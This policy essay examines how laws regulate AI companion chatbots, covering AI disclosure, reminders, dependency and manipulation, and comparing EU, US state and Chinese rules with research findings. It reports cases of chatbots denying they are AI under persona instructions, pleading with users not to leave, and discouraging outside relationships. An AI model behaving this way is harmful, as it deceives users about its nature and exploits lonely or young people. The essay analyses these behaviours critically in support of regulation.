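According to the guidelines, a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. Under a later passage, the information should be given at least once at the start of an interactive session, so a cautious provider would repeat it every session. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as products that children use, health or financial advice, and conversations with people in distress. The Commission names AI companions as an example, because users may become attached to them. It sets no interval for reminders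 and warns that people stop noticing a banner that is always there. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. The Siri of 2015 would have failed this test, and newer systems have failed it too. Gausen and colleagues asked six models in twenty different wordings whether they were human or AI, under 35 sets of instructions, with ten runs of each combination. Most of the models nearly always said they were AI when instructed to be a helpful assistant, but did so less than half the time when instructed to be a twenty-year-old woman called Jane. When the instructions also forbade the model to say it was AI, all six disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of replies. Under the same prohibition,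 the rate stayed below 25% even when the researchers added an instruction to always disclose when asked.

These models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old, and current ones may do better. Each test was a single question in English, with no prior conversation. But a short persona, which is roughly what turns a general model into Mia, was enough to change the answer. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train honest answers into the model itself, so that an operator cannot remove them with a sentence. They prefer this to constant interruptions because a user who enjoys the role-play can continue it and step out at any time.

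A duty to answer truthfully helps only people who ask whether they are talking to a machine, as its proponents acknowledge. Interrogators seldom asked this outright even in Jones and Bergen's imitation games, where their whole task was to catch a machine. A parent who gets a call in a child's cloned voice has far less reason to think of asking. The duty works as a supplement to a notice at the start of the conversation, and it places almost no burden on honest operators.

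### Reminder schedules in the states

American legislatures have mostly based the trigger on time intervals. MultiState's June survey, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), lists the intervals for eleven states.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
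| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No timed reminder | Every three hours |

The states' schedules differ in who gets a reminder and how often, but none depends on what the user and the system are talking about. If the clock restarts with each session, a teenager who talks to Mia for fifty minutes every night will never see a timed reminder in any of these states. The teenager's habit is probably more worrying than that of an adult in New York who spends a Sunday on a fantasy adventure, but the adult will see several reminders.

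A clock appeals largely because it is easy to program and inspect. The Commission's approach of asking whether the person seems confused is closer to the problem, but an operator has to build something that detects confusion, and a regulator has to judge whether it works. If a legislature required both a notice at the start of each session and a truthful answer on request, it would have much less need for the clock.

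### What disclosure changes

Chatbots have their strongest effect on record when people do not know they are talking to one. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A chatbot that did not disclose it was a bot sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

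The study treats this as a business problem and notes that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss. For a regulator, the same finding is a reason to specify when disclosure must happen. Article 50 requires notice by the first interaction, which rules out late disclosure. California's bot law requires clear and conspicuous disclosure but doesn't specify when.

Lost sales may not harm customers, who could have been better off without the product. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), found a harm that is harder to dismiss. They had 698 people play at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers told half of the players the truth about which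 it was. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent cheating. Its partners cooperated 46% of the time, against 41% for people with a human partner. But players cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Telling players that they were paired with a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which wiped out the bot's advantage.

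The prejudice against bots persisted through fifty rounds of good behaviour. It also persisted among another 190 players who were told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that a society might agree in advance to let some machines hide what they are, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. Asking each person for consent would not work, because a bot that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is a bot.

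The orchestra comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jury behind a screen knows it cannot see the player, and nobody tells it anything false. People who had agreed to such a policy would also have to wonder whether every stranger who wrote to them was a machine. The experiment measured cooperation in single games, not this wider harm. The finding still supports some flexibility for low-stakes systems, but in most settings where chatbots are now used, a notice seems worth a slight loss of cooperation.

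In both experiments, people learned something new from the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when they don't. In the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card before the chat and a banner throughout, both labeling the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

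| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or to how manipulative they found it. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there. Disclosing the instructions told people something new and halved the effect.

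Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive, and they required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, so the numbers would differ in ordinary use. They also can't say which part of the longer card caused the effect. Still, this is good evidence that a notice works by telling users something they don't know, and that users of ChatGPT or a labelled companion usually already know they are talking to an AI.

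Labelling a conversational partner as an AI slightly reduces attachment. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 492 students, who spent fifteen minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. A human or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. In the second study, average closeness afterwards was 3.72 when the researchers described the partner as an AI and 4.17 when they described it as human, regardless of which it really was. Students who were told their partner was an AI also wrote shorter answers, but they still felt about a point closer to it than they had before the conversation.

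When students thought their partner was human and the questions were personal, the model's answers made them feel closer to that partner than real people's answers did, apparently because the invented characters revealed more about themselves. A model has no childhood to reveal, so this closeness depended on false statements. Labeling the partner as an AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it. We cannot tell from the study what would happen after months with Mia, and none of these experiments tested a reminder repeated every three hours for weeks.

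### When a reminder hurts

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could do harm, in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, reports in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that they object to the laws' premise that people who remember they are talking to a machine will not become attached to it. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a machine.

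They suggest that knowing a chatbot isn't human may even strengthen attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminding them that it is a machine might therefore encourage them to confide more.

They worry most about people who are already isolated. Users can draw comfort from a companion while feeling sad that it is not a person, which the researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder that appears while someone is describing their loneliness points out that even this listener is not human. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a vulnerable person might come to think of death as a way of joining the chatbot, and notes that one young person who died had expressed this wish.

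The best reply to this argument is that it applies only to badly timed reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders are useful in some contexts. They want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026), Campos-Castillo's employer. They have no trial in which reminders made anyone worse. A legislator could answer that a child or a confused elderly person may need to be told more than once, and that the harm to isolated adults is so far a hypothesis.

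However, the experiments on labels don't refute the hypothesis. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were discussing public policy, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems, which was ethically sensible but left out the people the hypothesis concerns. While the evidence is this limited, a law should at least let an operator postpone a timed reminder when a user is in distress. At that moment, a referral to a person who can help is more useful than a reminder that the user is talking to software, and the state laws already require protocols for users who mention suicide.

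### "I feel sad"

An AI companion can pass every test of whether it discloses that it is an AI and still deceive. Asked whether it is human, it might say, "No, I'm an AI, and it makes me sad that you need to ask." Gausen and colleagues would count this as full disclosure because the first half is explicit and true, but their test doesn't examine the claim to feel sad.

That half can be understood as a line in a play. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot is best described as playing a character. On that view, the "I" in "I feel sad" refers to the character, and the sentence is no more a lie than an actor's announcement that he is dying. Brogan writes in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots* that changing how people talk about these systems could help them cope with the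 new kind of intelligence. The role-play account fits how the products work, since the operator's instructions create the character.

But an actor's audience knows it is watching a performance, and the play ends. A person who has talked to Mia for a year may not see the conversation as a performance, even if they chose a "romantic" character from a menu. Shanahan's account describes what the system is doing but doesn't show that the user knows this. The line still deceives a user who takes it as a report about the system.

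Some legislatures have assumed that chatbots are not sentient. New York's S9051B, for instance, bars a chatbot from deceiving minors about its "non-sentient nature". MultiState lists claims of being human or sentient among the output that most of the state laws try to keep from minors. The assumption makes enforcement easier because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a chatbot isn't sentient.

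AI companies disagree about whether their systems are sentient. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. The same report said that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Suleyman may well be right, but a company that honestly holds Anthropic's view faces a legal risk in New York. If a fourteen-year-old asks the company's chatbot whether it has feelings and the chatbot answers "Nobody knows for certain", the state could say that it deceived a child about its non-sentient nature.

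Legislators can avoid having to decide whether chatbots have feelings by borrowing from advertising law, where a company needs evidence before it claims that a pill cures colds, even if the pill works. No operator has good evidence that its chatbot is sad when a user logs off. The chatbot's own words are not evidence, because it learned from human writing and will express whatever mood its instructions call for. A rule against unsupported claims of feeling would prohibit "I feel sad" as a statement about the system but permit "Nobody knows for certain". The rule would still work if scientists later established that chatbots have feelings, or that they don't.

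The rule needs an exception for fiction, so that a character such as an innkeeper can mourn her brother. The exception should end when the user sincerely asks whether the feeling is real. Software will sometimes misidentify which questions are sincere, so the rule should require only reasonable efforts to recognize them.

### What an operator can truthfully be made to say

Statements that the government compels have to be true, and American free-speech law favours those that nobody can seriously dispute. The AI label meets that standard. So does "This chatbot is not a licensed nurse", which would correct a mistaken belief that the label does not. "This chatbot has no feelings" is more doubtful. Most people would agree with it, but a company that regards the question as open could object that the government was forcing it to take a side.

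An operator knows what it has told its product to do. Mia's operator could truthfully say, "We instruct this character to tell you that she misses you. We have no evidence that she does." Both sentences are true whether Anthropic or Suleyman is right. To correct the belief that the relationship is mutual, the operator could add that it may change or withdraw the character at any time. That is a fact about the contract, so the operator can state it without deciding what counts as friendship.

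Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card was a disclosure of this kind, and it worked where the plain label failed. Their participants were responding to a political campaign, however, and nobody has shown that a lonely user would respond the same way. The disclosure is also much blunter than "this is an AI", so Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning applies more strongly, and showing it at sign-up is safer than showing it during a bad night. An operator could also describe its instructions selectively, such as by mentioning Mia's warmth and leaving out an order to keep users talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit, so someone outside the company must be able to read the instructions.

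## Set the trigger for dependency

A man can know that Mia is an AI, read the instructions that make her say she misses him, and still be unable to stop talking to her. Dependency doesn't require a false belief, so no notice is certain to prevent it. Legislators have therefore started to restrict the features they suspect of causing it, such as notifications, long sessions and memory. The evidence is stronger for some of these restrictions than for others, and there is almost no research on memory, the most contested of these features.

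### How reliance could build up

Suppose the man has just moved to a new city and downloads Mia's app because he knows nobody there. Her first advantage is that she is always available. His old friends are asleep at two in the morning, but Mia answers within seconds, so he gets used to telling her about his bad days.

After a few weeks the app has stored notes on his divorce and his father's illness. To tell a colleague about either, he would have to start from the beginning and risk an awkward silence. Mia also agrees with him. When he complains that his colleagues are cold, she says they don't deserve him, which gives him one less reason to have lunch with them. Then the app starts to message him first, asking at six how his meeting went, and he opens it on an evening when he otherwise wouldn't have. When he mentions a weekend away, Mia says she will be lonely, and talking to her starts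 to feel like an obligation. By now the process may sustain itself, because the more evenings he spends with Mia, the fewer people he meets and the more he needs her.

Knox and colleagues treat most of these steps as traits of the product and trace each one to possible causes and harms. They class displays of need under a trait they call high attachment anxiety. One Replika user reported that the companion had said several times that he would prefer the user not to date anyone else. Another trait is the lack of a natural ending, since a companion never moves away or dies. The user has to end the relationship, and some feel guilty about deleting the account. They also list exact memory, because it makes the relationship unequal, and constant friendliness, which may leave users less able to tolerate friction with other people. They suggest that companies build in these traits partly because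 they train and design for engagement.

They present these links as hypotheses for others to test. The link involving displays of need has some experimental support. In one study they cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off. But that was a single decision about a robot, which is very different from relying on an app for months.

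A person can use a companion heavily and be attached to it without being dependent on it. A housebound woman might talk to one for four hours a day, ring her sister more often because it encouraged her to, and miss it badly if it disappeared. A student who talks to one for forty minutes a night may be worse off if he has stopped answering his friends and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if the person is worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this test, Mia might leave the lonely man better off than he would be alone and still harm him, if the same app without the pleading would have done him more good.

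### Relief in the short term

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a session with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the relief recurred over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

These experiments are good evidence about cause because the researchers decided what each participant talked to, but they are too short to show much about dependency. The man's first week with Mia would also have looked like a success. People have a reason to return to anything that reliably relieves an unpleasant feeling, so the same relief that benefits them may also put them at risk of dependency.

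### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The largest of the longer trials lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, so OpenAI was helping to study its own product. They recruited 2,539 people, paid $100 for finishing, and ended up with 981 participants.

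The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three tasks. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice. Depending on the task, participants discussed an assigned personal topic each day (such as what they felt grateful for), an assigned impersonal topic, or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

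The differences between conditions were small, and some were counterintuitive. The table shows estimates at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score and time spent. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and the other two scales from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower | 0.03 lower |
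| Engaging voice against text | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Personal topics against any topic | 0.03 higher | 0.06 lower | 0.03 lower |

The expressive voice and the personal topics produced slightly less dependence, though a legislator might have expected them to produce the most. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. If this result holds up, a law triggered only by emotional conversation could miss people who have come to rely on a chatbot for every small decision.

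Adjusting for time makes the voice result harder to interpret. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.35 for those given text. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for equally long hides that harm. The researchers found that the advantages of voice faded with longer use, and that heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

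Time spent using ChatGPT had the most consistent association with the outcomes. People who used it for longer ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers set only a daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Participants who started out lonelier did have more emotional conversations. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

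Even the longer use in the trial was also short by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether two or three hours a day is dangerous. It also provides little evidence on what draws people back to an app, because the researchers had told everyone to come back daily.

### A small group of heavy users

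*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reported the same trial alongside an analysis of ordinary use. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support, so that no person had to read them. They also received 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

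Even among these heavy users, most almost never triggered a given classifier. The emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group, so a regulator who asks an operator only for average session length or wellbeing could receive reassuring figures while several thousand people were in trouble.

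The analysis also followed heavy users over time. Most showed little change or became less emotional in their conversations, but a small group became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or an event in those users' lives, such as a bereavement, had caused this.

The two halves of the research show how easily usage records can mislead. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an intimate conversation choose to speak. An analyst with only the usage records might have concluded that voice made conversations more emotional.

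### Companion roles on Reddit

Most of the trial participants (71.5%) had never used a companion. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, studied enthusiasts instead. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion. They also used the model to sort the companions into ten roles and check for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a standard list: the companion dominates the user's thinking, regulates their mood, becomes an attachment, causes anxiety when absent, disrupts their life, or proves impossible to quit.

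Friends and romantic partners made up about two-thirds of the exchanges. Of the exchanges with romantic partners, 38% showed mood regulation and 15% showed strong attachment. Disruption to daily life appeared most often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), roles that most people would worry about less than romance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest stricter rules for romantic companions. Their figures give reason to doubt that romance is the right role to single out, although people whose lives are already in disorder may be the ones who look for a coach.

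These percentages describe posts, not people, and the signs are looser than the word "addiction" implies. One user wrote about sending a companion a picture of a burrito and ending up "completely distracted at work". The method counts this as two signs of addiction, but it may equally be a joke about a flirtation. Human annotators agreed with the model's addiction labels about 80% of the time on a small sample, but their agreement doesn't establish that a user is ill. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people who post about their companions are unusual, and recommend following users over time to find out what causes what.

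The study is more useful as a set of examples of what can happen. One companion helped a user with an eating disorder to eat and keep taking medication. Another user said they were anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend, and felt bad when they were with him because he was fake. Any trigger for dependency must apply to the second case but not the first.

### When a companion changes or disappears

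Two companies have unintentionally run something close to an experiment on how users react to loss. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025 OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's main interface when it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In each case the company chose the date for reasons unrelated to how any one user was feeling, so unhappy users choosing to leave cannot explain the distress that followed.

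In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that users felt their companion was no longer the same individual after the change, even though the app still worked and the companion kept its name. This feeling predicted how much they mourned and how little they thought of the replacement. The evidence for GPT-4o is more anecdotal. Knox and colleagues report that some of the many complaints came from people mourning the model, even though ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. Phang and colleagues had already found in a 2024 survey that heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to the chatbot's voice or personality.

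Both events show that losing a companion can cause real grief, but not that having it was bad for people. Owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies for Sony's robot dogs after the company stopped repairing them, and few would conclude that the dogs had been harmful. To tell dependency from attachment, a researcher would need to know how people were living before the change and whether they recovered or saw more of their friends afterwards. Online complaints can't provide this information or show how many users were not much bothered by the change.

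The grief does support rules about how a product ends. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep servers running, or a contractual duty to publish the code. Legislators should take similar care when their own rules change a product. From 1 January, New York's S9051B will stop companions from expressing emotions to minors or drawing on personal details from earlier sessions. A fifteen-year-old who has talked to Mia every night for a year may open the app that morning and find her changed, much as Replika's users found their companions changed. The state could have required operators to warn young users and phase the features out.

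### Which signs deserve a trigger

*Hours of use* are easy to count, and time had the most consistent association with bad outcomes in the trial. But that research provides no basis for a two-hour limit, and under any limit based on time alone, the housebound woman would count as a worse case than the student. Long hours make more sense as a reason for an operator to look closer than as proof of a problem. A cap for children is easier to defend, because parents already limit screen time for reasons other than addiction, such as sleep and homework.

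Unprompted emotional questions plausibly contribute to dependency, since they bring people back to the app on evenings when they don't need it, though none of the studies above isolated their effect. Restricting them would still take fairly little away from users, who can bring up a bad day themselves. The restriction should distinguish questions asked during a conversation from those sent as notifications. A chatbot can sensibly ask "How are you feeling?" while a user is talking about bullying, but sending the same question to a locked phone at midnight mostly serves to get the user to reopen the app.

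*Discouraging outside help* is the strongest candidate. It matches the part of the definition about displacing other people, it does harm whether or not the user is dependent, and an inspector can find it in a transcript. Hardly any legitimate product needs to tell a user to keep away from a doctor or a friend. The rule still needs careful drafting, because, as CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) points out, a ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could block basic public health warnings. The signed law kept those words, so a chatbot that tells a teenager with flu to stay at home is arguably in breach. A short exception for medical advice would fix that.

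The trigger won't catch the subtler case in which Mia never criticises the man's colleagues but is simply easier company. A duty to encourage outside contact may not help much either. In the trial, nearly 15% of the chatbot's text messages suggested social activities, yet people socialised slightly less by the end. Without a comparison group, nobody knows whether the messages helped. Clumsy advice of this kind can also hurt. One Reddit user shared good news with a companion called Riku and was shocked when it told them to meet real people.

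*The user's own signs of distress* are the trigger closest to the harm itself. But to detect them, an operator has to analyse people's most private conversations, and a classifier that mistakes a casual remark about food for a sign of addiction will interrupt many contented users. A narrower rule would respond only to what users say outright, such as "I've tried to delete this app three times", which needs no diagnosis. The rule could then require the operator to offer a way to cut down, such as quieter settings or a planned ending. Knox and colleagues mention a precedent for such an ending in some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left home without dying.

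*Memory* is the hardest to judge. It makes leaving harder, because a user who quits loses the only listener that has their whole history. The Raines blame memory in their lawsuit, but Fang and colleagues left it on for everyone in their trial, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the product.

### China's measures

China has gone furthest in addressing dependency directly in law. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and build on a long history of rules against young people's addiction to games and the internet. Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.ai case, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

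The measures cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* shows that they exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. The December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuous" and could have covered almost any chatbot. It is still unclear whether the final text covers general-purpose assistants, since the same product may both answer questions and regularly console a user.

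Technical standards may determine what counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft them. A dialogue would qualify if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. An engineer could test for these, but not for "meeting a user's social needs". However, the retailer's helpdesk bot could meet the last two when it consoles a grieving customer, so the rule would rely heavily on the word "continuous" to exclude it.

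Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not make replacing social contact an aim of the service. That second rule would let an inspector examine a company's targets as well as its transcripts. If the product team earned bonuses for evenings users spent with Mia instead of friends, that would be fairly clear evidence of a violation.

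When a provider finds signs of overdependence, it must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that the content comes from AI. This remedy is odd because dependent users nearly always know that already, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning about reminders applies most strongly to them. The provider must also draw attention to the time after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the translation applies it to anyone who passes two hours.

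China bans "virtual relatives or virtual companions" for minors. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the child is under fourteen. The ban is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden sentences, because an inspector can see whether an app offers a virtual boyfriend. But the ban would not cover the coaches that Agarwal and colleagues linked to disrupted lives. An operator might also relabel a virtual boyfriend as a study partner and leave its instructions much the same.

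The duty to allow exit is the best-drafted of the rules. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the interaction to obstruct the exit. Applying this rule requires no theory of addiction or judgement about the user's state of mind. Providers must also give advance notice of a closure where they can, and let users copy their chat history. These measures would have softened the losses described above.

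Fines are small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 where someone's life or health was harmed. The power to suspend a service probably matters more to a large company.

### California's default settings

California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, deals with dependency mainly through settings. Most of it applies from 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The statute requires four defaults for users under eighteen: memory across conversations is off, push notifications are off, each session ends after an hour, and daily use stops at two hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change them (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

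Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. It should not ask for purchases to keep the relationship going, or discourage the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety worry. Discouraging a child from telling an adult is the best-supported candidate for the dependency trigger.

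A default suits weak evidence because parents can turn memory on, without waiting for the legislature, if it turns out to be harmless for most children. But the choice depends on the parent. A sixteen-year-old whose parents would be furious to learn what the conversations are about can't change the settings, and may be the one who most needs somebody to talk to. The time limit also applies however the conversation is going, so an operator should make sure that the session doesn't end just after a child has mentioned suicide.

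SB 1119 also repeals the older rule requiring that minors be reminded to take a break every three hours. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, which would leave a gap of six months before the new time limits begin.

| | China | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | All users, with extra rules for minors | Children, and everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | Minors, and adults who have not passed an age check |
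| Time | Reminder after two continuous hours | One hour a session, two hours a day, by default | No limit |
| Memory | No limit, but users can delete their history | Off by default, with exceptions | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Unprompted contact | No specific rule | Push notifications off by default | No unsolicited questions about emotions |
| Outside help | No harming of real relationships | Reasonable measures against discouraging it | No encouragement to avoid it |
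| Leaving | Must stop promptly | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | No specific rule, though emotional appeals are banned |

### What a child loses without memory

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars details from "any previous user session", even one that ended ten minutes ago. People call the restriction a twelve-hour limit, but the twelve hours matter only if a single session lasts longer than that.

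This gives an attached teenager a reason not to close the chat. Mia remembers the whole day while the session stays open, but she can use none of it once the session ends. A rule meant to weaken the habit could therefore make sessions longer. California's one-hour cap prevents that, but New York has no similar cap.

The most serious loss concerns safety. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday asks how many of her mother's sleeping pills are dangerous. Monday's conversation changes what Tuesday's question means, but New York's rule, read literally, stops the chatbot from using that conversation. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so an operator there can connect the two messages. It can also warn about a known allergy.

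The rule also makes dependency harder to notice. A chatbot that cannot use what a boy said about his wellbeing last week cannot detect that this is the fortieth night he has described himself as friendless. China requires providers to act on signs of overdependence, which assumes that they can detect such patterns. New York has barred the use of some of the evidence that this approach needs.

AI tutors and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils would also become less useful. The signed law still permits both, so CCIA overstated the harm when it argued that the bill would effectively eliminate them. But a child with a learning disability may have to explain the same difficulty every afternoon. CCIA also warns that children will move to foreign or underground apps. Some probably will, but CCIA doesn't estimate how many, and the same objection could be made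 to most rules that protect children.

However, a companion that remembers a child's secrets can more easily keep the child as a user than one that forgets them. Forgetting also protects a teenager who confides something during a bad week and would rather not have it brought up later. These are decent reasons to limit memory in products sold as friends, even before anyone has measured the effect.

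What a system uses a memory for is a better test than how old the memory is. Recalling that a pupil struggles with fractions helps with the next lesson, and recalling an overdose threat may save a life. Bringing up last month's breakup to restart a conversation the child had dropped does neither. California comes closer to this test by exempting safety information and user preferences, including educational settings. For users aged sixteen and over, it also allows memory by default if the operator has effective safeguards, including some that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has identified as risky.

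An operator could largely determine whether memory causes dependency. It could switch memory off for a random half of a group of consenting adults, leave everything else the same for three months, and then ask both halves how often they had seen their friends.

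## Set the trigger for manipulation

A chatbot can manipulate someone in one sentence, whereas dependency takes months to develop. If the man tells Mia he is going to bed and she says there is something he should know first, he may stay up another ten minutes, even if he isn't dependent on her and believes nothing false. Several laws now restrict this kind of influence. Their drafters had to distinguish it from the ordinary influence of a friend, a teacher or an advertisement, and they did so in different ways, so the laws differ on whether Mia's reply is restricted.

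### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) discusses advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers. A girl can read the whole advertisement without knowing that a company timed it for when she was feeling low.

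On this account, "I want to say one more thing" is manipulative if the user doesn't notice that it is meant to keep him from leaving. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder to classify, because its purpose is obvious. A defender of the account could say that the company's interest in longer sessions stays hidden. But most adults know that app companies want their attention, and the plea may work on them anyway.

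On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, has called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This covers the open plea as well as the teaser, but it may also cover background music, a good joke and the chapter endings of a thriller. And it does not easily cover a manipulator who uses true reasons. If Mia accurately tells the man that nobody else he knows is awake, she has given him a fact that bears on his decision.

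A third account treats manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator picks words because they work and doesn't care whether they show the other person a good reason. The influence can be hidden or open, and the words true or false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly describes a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true. Mia's remark about the man's sleeping friends would count as manipulation if the app would have produced whatever kept him talking, true or not.

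### When nobody intends it

The three accounts differ on whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone. "Targeting" and "exploiting" sound like intentional acts, so under the first account the manipulator is most naturally the company. The second account concerns what happens in the person's head and requires no intention. That makes it easier for a regulator to apply, but it would also count a crying baby as a manipulator. The third account seems unworkable at first because software cares about nothing, so indifference doesn't distinguish Mia from a bus timetable.

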